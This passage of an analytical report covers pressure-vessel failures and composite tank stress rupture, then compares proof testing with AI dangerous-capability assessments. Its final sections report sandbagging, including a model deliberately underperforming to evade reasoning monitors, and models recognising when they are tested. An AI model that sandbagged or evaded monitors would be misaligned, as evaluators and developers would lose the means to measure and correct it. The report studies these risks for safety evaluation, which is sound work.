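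TWI's *Union Oil Amine Absorber Tower* reports that a later assessment, which included the stress left by welding, predicted failure even in steel without hydrogen. The extra stress would not have to be large, because the opening rises with the square of the stress. Another 22 MPa across the crack would raise the opening from 0.064 to 0.17 mm, and welding can leave local stresses of about 300 MPa in this steel. Wilkowski, however, argues that such local stresses seldom contribute to fracture unless the metal is very brittle.

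Hydrogen probably played a part. In the hydrogen-charged samples, cracks began to tear at an opening of 0.032 mm, half the opening calculated for the tower. But the length of the crack mattered more than either effect. A semicircular crack that pierced the same wall would have been 50 mm long, and its tip would have opened by about 0.002 mm, far too little to tear even the embrittled steel.

### What a pressure test could have shown

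It is not clear whether the refinery pressure-tested the tower after the 1974 repair. NBS did not receive details of the repair procedure, and Schmeilski describes the repair without mentioning a test. The tower's original design data list a hydrostatic test at 345 psi, 1.5 times the design pressure of 230 psi.

If the refinery had repeated that test, the axial stress would have been about 60 MPa, and by the rule above, a long crack would have given way only if it went at least 88 percent of the way through the wall. Any cracks left by the welding were probably a millimetre or two deep, so the test would have missed them. It would also have used water, without the hydrogen sulphide that made the cracks grow over the next ten years. The test might still have helped, since an overload can relieve part of the stress left by welding.

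A later test could have caught the crack only shortly before it leaked. The tower would have failed a test once the crack reached 88 percent of the wall thickness, and it would have leaked in service at 93 percent, about 1.3 mm deeper. If the crack grew steadily for ten years, it grew that last 1.3 mm in six or seven months. A test during the April 1984 shutdown might have exposed it, but in 1982 the tower would have passed with a crack about three-quarters of the way through the wall.

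Inspection could have found the cracks much earlier. When NBS examined the pieces with magnetic particles, it found several hundred signs of cracking near the welds around the new ring. The refinery had inspected the tower every two years, but mostly by eye and with an ultrasonic thickness gauge. In April 1984 every reading on the shell was above the nominal thickness. Such a gauge detects thinning from corrosion, but a narrow upright crack removes hardly any metal.

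After the accident, other refineries looked for the same damage. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Ways to Deal With Wet H2S Cracking Revealed by Study*, many of the cracks they found were severe, and they replaced a significant number of vessels. OSHA drafted a letter warning refinery managers that vessels in amine service were prone to cracking and could fail catastrophically. IChemE's *Romeoville Incident Summary 23 Jul 84* recommends heat treatment after welding for all equipment and piping that carries MEA, whatever its temperature. It also says the 1974 repair should have included a bakeout, in which welders heat the old steel to drive out hydrogen before welding.

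## Composite gas tanks that can fail under steady pressure

A composite overwrapped pressure vessel (COPV) is a thin metal liner wound with strong fibre set in resin. It can burst without a measurable crack, unlike the tower at Lemont, which broke at cracks that inspectors could have found. The fibre can give way after days or years at constant pressure, which engineers call stress rupture. Spacecraft designers use COPVs because they are light. Thesken, Murthy and Phoenix, in *Composite Overwrap Pressure Vessels*, cite early work for the space shuttle that reported a weight saving of 25 to 30 percent over titanium spheres.

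### How a COPV carries its load

The liner keeps the gas in, because the resin in the wrap cracks when stretched hard. The liner also carries part of the pressure, typically a third to a half in the load-sharing designs the shuttle used, and the wrap carries the rest.

The maker changes this division by overloading each new tank once, a step called autofrettage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the liner carries a third of the pressure until its share reaches 1,500 psi and it yields. The maker raises the pressure to 6,000 psi. The liner still carries only 1,500, so the wrap carries the other 4,500. As the pressure falls to zero, both spring back elastically. The liner's share drops by 2,000 psi and the wrap's by 4,000, which leaves the wrap squeezing the liner at 500 psi. At a working pressure of 4,500 psi, the liner then carries 1,000 and the wrap 3,500.

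The compression in the liner lowers its tension during service, which slows fatigue in the metal. But the fibres then carry more of the load and stay in tension even when the tank is empty.

### Why the fibres can fail later

The slow change happens in the resin. Parker and Prosser (2026), in *Mechanics Leading to Stress Rupture Failure*, a NASA memorandum, work through the simplest case, with all the carbon fibres running in the direction of the load. The fibres fill 60 percent of the volume and have a stiffness of 291 GPa, about 50 times that of the resin. The resin's share of the load is therefore

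(0.4 × 5.69) / (0.6 × 291 + 0.4 × 5.69) = 0.013

Under steady load the resin creeps, meaning it keeps stretching and gradually stops carrying its share of the load. That share, 1.3 percent, passes to the fibres, quickly at first and then ever more slowly, so the stress in the fibres rises even though the pressure stays constant.

In a real tank the fibres run in several directions and some break, so the rise is larger. NASA recorded the strain (the stretch as a fraction of length) in 17 carbon tanks held under pressure for 1,385 hours (58 days) and extrapolated it to ten years. The strain grew by 3.3 percent on average, with a statistical upper bound of 5.4 percent. Carbon fibre itself does not creep, so the stress in the fibres must grow by the same percentage. By this reasoning, an average tank of that design would fail by stress rupture only if the pressure had already brought its fibres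 to about 97 percent of their strength.

This also explains why the time of failure looks random. Tanks of the same design differ in strength. If a laboratory holds a batch at the same pressure, a tank with 1 percent of its strength to spare fails early, one with 3 percent to spare may fail much later, and one with 10 percent to spare never fails. Tests have found that most failures come soon after the hold begins.

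An inspector could not find the critical flaw in a composite tank. *Fiber Breakage Model for Carbon Composite Stress Rupture Phenomenon* (Murthy, Phoenix and Grimes-Ledesma, 2010) divides the fibres of a tank 75 cm across into pieces 0.1 mm long, roughly the distance over which a broken fibre transfers its load to its neighbours. The wrap contains about a trillion such pieces. When the tank is loaded to half its strength, about one piece in 8,000 has already broken, so a sound tank contains more than 100 million breaks. The tank bursts when enough breaks occur side by side to overload the fibres around them. In the paper's example, five adjacent breaks are enough. Because a carbon fibre is only about 0.005 mm thick, a cluster that size would be too small to see.

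### The shuttle's Kevlar tanks

Each shuttle orbiter carried 24 composite overwrapped pressure vessels (COPVs), 19 to 40 inches across, with titanium liners wrapped in Kevlar, a strong plastic fibre. A burst could have destroyed the vehicle. According to *Material Issues in Space Shuttle Composite Overwrapped Pressure Vessels*, by Sutter, Jensen and colleagues, the tanks date from the late 1970s and early 1980s and were originally certified for ten years. In 1988 Rockwell extended the certification to 20 years after three tests, which NASA's reviewers later judged too insensitive to show whether the wrap had aged. Nobody carried out the recertification due in 1998.

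NASA also kept similar tanks under pressure on the ground so that any failures from age should happen there first. Some of these tanks burst, and in early 2004 the agency began an independent investigation.

The investigators found that engineers had overestimated the fibres' strength. The engineers had predicted the tanks' life using a strength figure from nine test vessels with rubber liners. Thesken and colleagues calculated the fibre stress at which actual shuttle tanks had burst in qualification tests and found it was as much as 23 percent lower than that figure. Fibres that seemed to be working at 50 percent of their strength could have been at 65 percent.

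A standard model of stress rupture shows how much this matters. It gives the probability of failure by time t as

F = 1 − exp(−[(σ/σ_ref)^ρ × t/t_ref]^β)

where σ is the fibre stress, and the other symbols are constants fitted to test results. For Kevlar, Murthy and colleagues use ρ = 24 and β = 1.625. If the strength σ_ref is 23 percent lower, the time to reach any given probability of failure shrinks by a factor of about 500. While the probability is small, it rises by a factor of about 27,000. Thesken and colleagues likewise put the increase at several orders of magnitude. They warned that nobody had measured the tension left in the wrap by autofrettage, and that a lower value would make the tanks safer than they had calculated.

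Parker and Prosser know of no COPV failure on an operating space vehicle that anyone has traced to stress rupture alone.

### A safe time, or strength used up

Each of these tanks passes a proof test, commonly at 1.25 to 1.5 times working pressure. Experts have disagreed for years about whether the test protects against stress rupture.

One argument for proof testing is that it breaks tanks with weak fibres, which are also the most likely to fail later. Reeder (2012), in *Composite Stress Rupture*, adds a second benefit. A tank that has just survived the test is at least as strong as the proof load, so it should be safe for the time its strength takes to decay to the working load. Reeder's model allows for some strength lost in the test itself and still predicts a large net gain.

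The case for the test is even stronger under the standard model, in which wear adds up as time multiplied by stress to the power ρ. If a five-minute test loads the fibres to two-thirds of their strength and service loads them to half, each minute of the test causes as much wear as (4/3)^ρ minutes of service. The whole test then equals about three and a half days of service for Kevlar. For carbon, with ρ = 72, it equals about 9,400 years, so a carbon tank that survives should hardly ever fail afterwards.

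Murthy and colleagues regard this result as an artefact, because the model behind it leaves out the fibres that the test breaks. In their own model, a proof test creates clusters of broken fibres that would not have formed at working pressure, and these clusters grow as the resin around them creeps. For one carbon tank, they calculated that the test could reduce reliability by "two nines", for example by raising the chance of failure from one in a million to one in 10,000. They advised choosing the proof pressure carefully.

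They also admitted that their model was too pessimistic and that nobody had rigorously tested it. For a set of 13 tanks on a one-year mission, the estimated chance of a failure ranged from nearly one in ten to one in 100,000, depending on the model. That range is too wide to base a decision on, and they called for experiments.

### NASA's strands and small tanks

NASA held resin-coated carbon strands and 7.5-litre carbon tanks at loads well above those of a normal proof test. Some of the specimens that survived were then loaded until they broke. *Proof Test Screening as a Mitigation Against Stress Rupture Failure* (Parker and Prosser, March 2026) compares them with specimens that had not been held this way.

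| | Carbon strands | Small tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Loading before the experiment | None | Autofrettage, then a proof test at 1.26 times working pressure |
| Hold, relative to working load | 1.57 to 1.77 | 1.33 to 1.60 |
| Length of hold | One week | 15 hours to about 4.5 years |
| Broken without a completed hold | 85 | 66 |
| Broken after surviving a hold | 155 | 44 |
| Survivors left unbroken | 505 | 75 |

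The working load for the strands is an estimate. The tanks held for about 4.5 years were at the three lower pressures, up to 1.49 times working pressure. At the highest pressure, a fault at the test site let the pressure out of 65 of the 74 tanks after 15 hours instead of the planned 53 days. Even so, that pressure was above the tanks' design burst pressure.

Parker and Prosser found no detectable difference in strength in either experiment. They argue that this is expected, because a fibre that breaks in a proof test would have broken at the same pressure in a burst test. Acoustic emission tests on other COPVs support this argument, since these tanks, like many metals, stay nearly silent on a second loading until the pressure nears its previous peak.

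However, the survivors were a selected group. Of the 730 strands put into the hold experiment, 22 broke while the load was rising and 48 more broke during the week. Nearly a tenth, presumably the weakest, were therefore gone before the rest were measured. The comparison group included the 22 strands that broke during loading and 63 others not selected by strength. If the hold did no harm, the survivors should look stronger than that group, so equal strength would be a sign that the hold had weakened them somewhat.

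Parker and Prosser's analysis partly allows for this. They fitted one curve to all the results, including the survivors that were never broken, which were known only to be stronger than the load they had held. But they describe no correction for the missing weak strands when they compare the survivors with the others, and they don't give the smallest loss of strength they could have detected.

The experiment rules out a large loss of strength, but a rough calculation suggests it could have missed a small one. If strengths follow a normal distribution, removing the weakest tenth raises the average by about 0.2 standard deviations. Comparing 155 survivors with the 63 unselected strands also has a sampling error of about 0.15 standard deviations. A loss of up to half a standard deviation could therefore go unnoticed. If the strands varied in strength by 5 percent, which is an assumption, that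 is a loss of 2 or 3 percent.

All the tanks had already been through autofrettage and a proof test, so the results can show whether a second, harsher overload does harm, but not whether the first one did.

Burst strength may also not be the right thing to measure. If a proof test only breaks fibres that would break anyway on the way to a burst, a burst test cannot reveal the damage. Murthy and colleagues were worried about how a tank that starts out with extra broken fibres would hold up over years at working pressure. Parker and Prosser do not report the direct experiment, which would be to hold proof-tested and untested tanks at the same pressure and compare how long they last.

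The best evidence against this worry comes from tanks that were proof tested and then held well above working pressure for about 4.5 years, longer than many missions last. If clusters of fibre breaks had been growing all that time, they should have weakened the surviving tanks, but NASA saw no sign of weakening. The evidence now favours the view that a proof test does little harm to carbon tanks, though it can't settle the matter for Kevlar tanks, which NASA did not test in this work.

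### A limit on strain instead of a predicted lifetime

Even if the test does no harm, an engineer needs to know how long its protection lasts. The older method was to calculate the safe time from accelerated tests, which use pressures high enough to make tanks fail within months. In its 2024 study of the strands and tanks, summarised by Parker and Prosser, NASA found serious faults in this method.

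Carbon tanks need an extreme overload before enough of them fail, and at such loads they may fail in a different way. With the exponent of 114 that Murthy and colleagues use for a similar carbon fibre, one hour at 1.6 times the working stress would count as about 10^23 hours of service, more than a billion times the age of the universe. Full-sized tanks are also too expensive to burst in large numbers, so laboratories use strands, but these were a poor guide even to small tanks, whose strengths fitted a different statistical distribution. In the talk *Advances in Stress Rupture Modeling*, Driscoll (2024), a statistician on the project, said that a proper analysis of the data contradicted accepted theories of stress rupture.

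Parker and Prosser therefore propose a criterion that does not predict a time of failure. Engineers fix strain gauges to a tank and record the strain P at proof pressure. They then bring the tank to working pressure, record the strain M, and hold it there for a while as the strain creeps upwards. From that creep they extrapolate the strain L at the end of the tank's planned life. If L stays below P, the fibres will never be stretched as far in service as they were in the test, and the tank should not fail by stress rupture. With a safety factor SF, the condition is

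SF × (L − M)/M < (P − M)/M

A proof test at 1.25 times working pressure takes the strain about 25 percent above its working value. The 17 monitored tanks had an upper bound of 5.4 percent for creep over ten years. The largest safety factor they could meet is

25 / 5.4 = 4.6

At a proof factor of 1.5, it would be 50/5.4, or about 9.3. NASA held those tanks above working pressure, so they probably crept more than they would in service.

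The rule for Apollo's titanium tanks was similar. It required any crack that survived the test to stay below the threshold for growth. Here the fibres have to stay below a strain they have already survived. The margin also covers the small loss of strength that the burst tests could have missed. A tank that survived 1.25 times its working load and then lost 3 percent of its strength could still carry 1.21 times its working load, which is more than the 1.05 times that creep would require.

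The method works on the tanks that will fly, and the hold does not damage them. But it requires extrapolating in time, by a factor of about 60 for the ten-year figure, and depends on the fibres keeping their strength. Parker and Prosser exclude service at much higher temperatures than the test, or in radiation that could weaken the material. Their mechanics assume that the fibre does not creep, so the numbers would not apply to Kevlar.

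The gauges measure strain only where they are fixed, and Parker and Prosser recommend fixing them to the smooth middle of the tank, where readings vary least. A gauge there would probably not register a gouge near one end, and the test cannot reveal a gouge made later. The National Board, the American organisation of boiler and pressure vessel inspectors, points out that weak fibres scattered through a wrap break harmlessly in the proof test. But a blow that cuts many fibres in one place can lower the burst pressure below what the safety factor requires.

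### Cracks in the liner

The strain criterion covers only the fibres. The metal liner can still crack by fatigue, and it is often so thin that the usual calculation, linear elastic fracture mechanics, is doubtful. Raju and colleagues warn that this method assumes a crack much shallower than the wall, and may overestimate the life of liners as they get thinner. The liners in NASA's small tanks were 0.06 inches thick, while NASA assumes that a standard penetrant inspection could miss a crack 0.075 inches deep.

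Under guidance NASA issued in 2024, engineers may calculate how long a crack would take to grow through a liner that stays elastic in service after autofrettage. If a liner yields again in service, they have to show its life by testing. Later NASA guidelines draw on cases in which the agency had found that a method of showing liner life was not cautious enough.

### The Starship explosion of June 2025

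On the night of 18 June 2025, Ship 36, an upper stage of SpaceX's Starship rocket, exploded on a test stand in Texas (Spaceflight Now, *Next Starship explodes on test stand*, 2025). SpaceX was loading it with liquid methane and liquid oxygen to test its six engines. The company had cleared the area and nobody was hurt.

Wccftech's *Elon Musk Reveals Why SpaceX’s Starship Rocket Might Have Exploded Yesterday* quotes Musk as saying that early data pointed to a nitrogen COPV that "failed below its proof pressure". SpaceX's later account, in *SpaceX Starship Flight 10*, gives the most probable cause as "undetectable or under screened damage" to a COPV in the payload bay. The tank burst and broke the structure around it, and the propellants mixed and caught fire.

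If that tank had passed a proof test, it must have been weaker on 18 June than on the day of the test. Creep in the resin is an unlikely cause, since it adds only a few percent to the fibre stress. Handling damage would explain the failure better, though SpaceX's wording leaves open whether the damage occurred after the tank's last check or was already there and went undetected.

The company's remedies address both possibilities. It put protective covers on the tanks during assembly and introduced a new way of inspecting them for internal damage, according to *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures*. It also lowered the tanks' operating pressure, which widens the margin between that pressure and the pressure of any proof test they have already passed. For a tank tested at 1.25 times its operating pressure, cutting that pressure by 10 percent would raise the proof factor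 to 1.39.

SpaceX also added proof tests before it loads propellant, late enough to expose damage done during assembly. A tank that bursts at that point can still wreck a stage, as may have happened to Booster 18 five months later, but there is no propellant to burn.

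## What a passed AI assessment bounds, and for how long

A tank that passes its proof test can weaken before it flies. AI developers face a similar problem when they test whether a model could help someone cause a disaster. A model that fails at a dangerous task in March may manage it in September, after further training or with better software around it.

In a dangerous-capability assessment, the developer or an outside evaluator tries to get a model to do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one. The task might be to break into a well-defended computer network, or to solve the laboratory problems a novice would meet in making a biological weapon. The model passes if it fails the task, which the assessors take as evidence that its ability is below the level of concern. Most developers' safety policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and compare test results with them, according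 to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The assessors have to draw out as much of the model's ability as they can. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they use the strongest settings, the best available software and a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. OpenAI still regards the result of any one round as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. A proof test gives a ceiling on crack size, whereas a lower bound on a model's ability, taken literally, can show that the model is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

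### The proof test and the assessment, term by term

The comparison below is this report's own reasoning and does not come from the developers' policies.

| Proof test | AI assessment |
|---|---|
| Test pressure | How hard the assessors try to draw out the ability |
| Working pressure | How hard users and attackers will try |
| Proof factor | The assessors' effort divided by the attackers' |
| Screened crack size | The greatest ability the model could have and still fail the tasks |
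| Critical crack size | The ability at which the model could cause the harm |
| Subcritical crack growth | Gains from training, tools and methods after the test |
| Service conditions | Who uses the model, for what, and with which tools |
| Time between tests | How much time or change the developer allows before the next assessment |

A proof test screens out dangerous cracks because it is harsher than service. AI assessors often can't make their tests harsher than real use, because they may have a few weeks, while thousands of people can spend months on a released model. If attackers try harder than the assessors did, the assessment is like a pressure test run below working pressure, which a vessel can pass even with a crack that will break it in service.

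Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out an ability than the company puts into testing for it, so it calls for cautious tests. It makes an exception for AI research because the company does not expect anyone else to work much harder at that than it does. In the table's terms, the proof factor for AI research should be at least about 1.

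If effort just means repeated attempts, an assessor can calculate what the factor is worth. Suppose a model tries a task N times and always fails. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting that to 5 percent gives the highest p that the test leaves open, with 95 percent confidence. An attacker who then makes k attempts succeeds at least once with a chance of at most

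1 − (1 − p)^k = 1 − 0.05^(k/N)

| Test attempts for each attack attempt (N/k) | Highest chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Assessors who make only as many attempts as the attacker rule out very little. To bound the attacker's chance of success at 5 percent, they need about 60 times as many attempts. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that the attacker uses the same methods as the assessors, and that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. Recognizing success is easy for a computer break-in but hard for a biological weapon, where checking requires laboratory work.

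### How a model can gain ability after it passes

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same while people use it, so a released model has nothing like a slowly deepening crack. Its danger can still grow, because people find new ways to use it and developers build new versions from it. Apollo's propellant tanks are a closer comparison than the handbook's steel vessel, because they cracked after engineers filled them with methanol, a fluid their proof test had not allowed for.

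Further training can add a great deal without a better base model. Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining had left them about equally good at predicting text. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A developer who retested only when the base model improved would have missed it. (The comparison does not isolate the training, because o3 also spends more computing time on each answer.)

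Even a small amount of training can carry over to tasks it did not cover. In an April 2026 experiment described in METR's *Notes*, researchers gave four models a little extra training in following instructions about how to write out their reasoning. On different tasks, the models' average success at following such instructions rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent. This skill matters for safety because developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and a model with more control over that text could be harder to monitor.

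Better prompting can improve a model's results without any training. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its assessments had left out two basic techniques, according to its page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. Best-of-N takes the best of several attempts, which uses more computing time per answer. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but any competent user could have added both techniques the day after the test.

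The software that runs a model as an agent, often called a harness, can also improve independently of the model. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model, with an updated harness, completed the tasks in a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol with the old harness. That figure combines the effects of the new model and the updated harness, and it measures speed rather than success. Speed alone would still help an attacker who had a fixed amount of time. With 1.9 times as many attempts, an attacker whose chance of success was at most 5 percent in the table would have a chance of up to 9 percent.

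### When a developer has to test again

Google DeepMind's rule is closest to how engineers treat a cracked vessel. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. After further training on a later version, it checks whether the model's abilities have changed materially. If they have, and the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks, it repeats the full assessment.

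Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below the level of ability it regards as critical. These are meant to warn if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company calls the gap a safety buffer and says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. Its framework doesn't give a number for the size of the buffer.

Suppose a score of 80 on some test is the critical level and models gain 10 points in six months. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 70. If models improved seven times as fast, one that scored 69 could reach 80 in about four weeks. The company would have to test roughly every month, or lower the threshold so far that almost every model triggered an alert.

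OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what its systems can do. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further or publishing its weights. A smaller update is covered only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds a time limit. For its most capable models under the EU's AI Act, the company decides every six months whether to update its published risk assessment. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due within a month. Even deciding whether abilities have changed requires some testing, and the company says it may run lighter evaluations for this. A new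 technique circulating among attackers doesn't change the model, so the company has to watch for such techniques separately, as its 2025 framework says it does.

OpenAI describes its safety margin in terms of the burden of proof. It has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from internal tests in August 2026, while Astra was still in preparation, that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities. An inspector who rejected a pressure vessel because its test was inconclusive would be applying the same rule.

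Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now publishes its main report, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each model release. Each report describes the company's models as of a stated date up to 30 days before publication, so its evidence may be seven months old by the time the next one appears. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public.

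Those timing rules contain no numerical buffer, although Anthropic used to have one. Its first policy, from 2023, called for tests that left room for a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, the company admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

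In 2024 Anthropic also doubled the time between assessments, from three months to six. It had finished one round three days late and wanted to avoid rushed work. This may have been a good trade, because a more thorough test rules out smaller dangers and can justify a longer wait. But Anthropic's reason was the quality of the tests, whereas an engineer who doubled a vessel's test interval would have to show that cracks grew slowly enough to allow it.

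### A growth rate that changed within months

AI developers do have one quantity they can measure from model to model, which is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. It measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards for developers.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the pretraining losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 (2022). OpenAI had measured them all on the same set of text from its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A margin that would have lasted six months at the old rate would last about 26 days at the new one.

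The analysis describes successive models, so it bears on how far an old assessment applies to the next model. It does not show that a model already in use is improving, or how long the faster rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that two years of delayed research at OpenAI simply produced results all at once. At the old rate, two years of progress would be 0.044, which the new rate covers in a little over three months. A backlog of that size cannot explain the whole change unless the delay had itself made the old rate too low. gw does think that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining in those years, and adds that it then had spare computing power for larger training runs.

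If gw is right, the rate may fall again, and a test interval based on the past few months would be needlessly short. But an interval set in January 2026 from four years of steady data would have been much too long. An engineer who has measured how fast cracks grow in a given steel can expect that steel to behave the same way next year.

The choice of measure also matters. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December on why two broader indices of capability show no such break. METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. An earlier speed-up did show in measures of capability. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results and checked how well each predicted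 data not used in the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, driven by models trained to reason before they answer.

Pretraining loss does not reflect that kind of gain because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written for Anthropic, it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Pachocki had suggested that each company commit to limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The timing of the next safety check would then depend on the size of the change instead of the calendar, which suits a growth rate that nobody can predict. But a limit on loss alone would not have triggered a check between GPT-4o and o3, and Lorica notes that it would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

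### No agreed critical size

Nobody can calculate the level of ability at which an AI model becomes dangerous, and well-informed people can disagree about whether a model has reached it.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it crossed if, among other possibilities, overall progress is twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. Applying this criterion requires estimating how fast the field would have moved without that help. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

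METR later disagreed with Anthropic about newer models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data, but this did not settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning as Oak Ridge checked the calculations for the Belgian reactors.

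In a separate METR review from October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

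A pass does not stay valid for long if the model is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm. The conclusion weakens with every gain in ability, and the methods used to reach it may not show when it stops being true.

### A model that does worse in the test

Unlike steel, an AI model might behave differently because someone is testing it. For example, it might perform worse in an assessment than it would in real use, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

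A model that holds back even modestly could defeat a safety buffer. In the invented example, the critical score is 80 and the alert threshold is 70. A model able to score 85 would be past the critical level, but if it held back by a fifth, it would score 68 and set off no alert.

Reading the model's written reasoning may not catch this. OpenAI found that models of GPT-6 Astra's class could evade its monitors of that reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where researchers told the models to try.

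eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in some of those tests, Astra escaped detection by deliberately underperforming as instructed. This shows that the model can do so, but not that it would choose to without the instruction. OpenAI says Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

Models are also getting better at recognising some kinds of test. METR researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of how models behave and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists greater awareness of testing, hidden abilities and sudden changes as models grow among the ways its conclusions could be wrong.

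OpenAI's 2025 framework says assessors can deal with sandbagging by finding a method that overcomes it or by using a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it. The second option is like assuming high toughness when calculating the screened crack size. But engineers have toughness data to guide their assumption, and nobody has comparable data on how much a model might hold back. Assessors could give a model the same task under several descriptions and compare its scores, but a model that held back under all of them would show no gap.

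An assessment with automatic scoring may instead overstate what a model can usefully do. METR found that about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Overstating ability is the safer error when the question is whether a model is dangerous.

### What an expiry date could and could not do

The parallel is most useful as a reason to give every pass an end date and to state the growth assumption behind that date. Developers and evaluators already publish some of this information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states the four weeks it assessed. Anthropic's risk reports have a coverage date. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its conclusions about two Claude models also applied to later models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer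 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). OpenAI records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold.

A fuller statement might say that a result applies to one model with a named set of tools, that it lapses after four months or any further training, and that it assumes better prompting and software will add no more than 10 points to a given test score in that time. The 10-point estimate could easily be wrong, but unlike a bare pass, it gives other people something to check against new results each month, and they could withdraw the pass early if the gains came faster.

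The case against the parallel is that it makes AI assessment seem more reliable than it is. The vessel owner in the handbook derives the two-year interval from a measured crack growth rate, a known load and a calculable critical crack size. Without equivalent figures for AI, the four-month limit would be a guess, and a company might treat the expiry date as permission to stop looking for problems until then. Unlike the load on a vessel, attackers also search for whatever the assessors missed.

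Developers can reduce the first danger by treating the date as the deadline for the next test, setting triggers for testing sooner, and continuing to monitor how people use the model. They should not describe the date as a guaranteed life. Retesting helps only if developers can still act on a bad result. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, just as an owner can take a vessel out of service. Once the company has published the weights, people can keep using their copies whatever a later assessment finds, so the test before release has to allow for every tool and training method that anyone may later apply.
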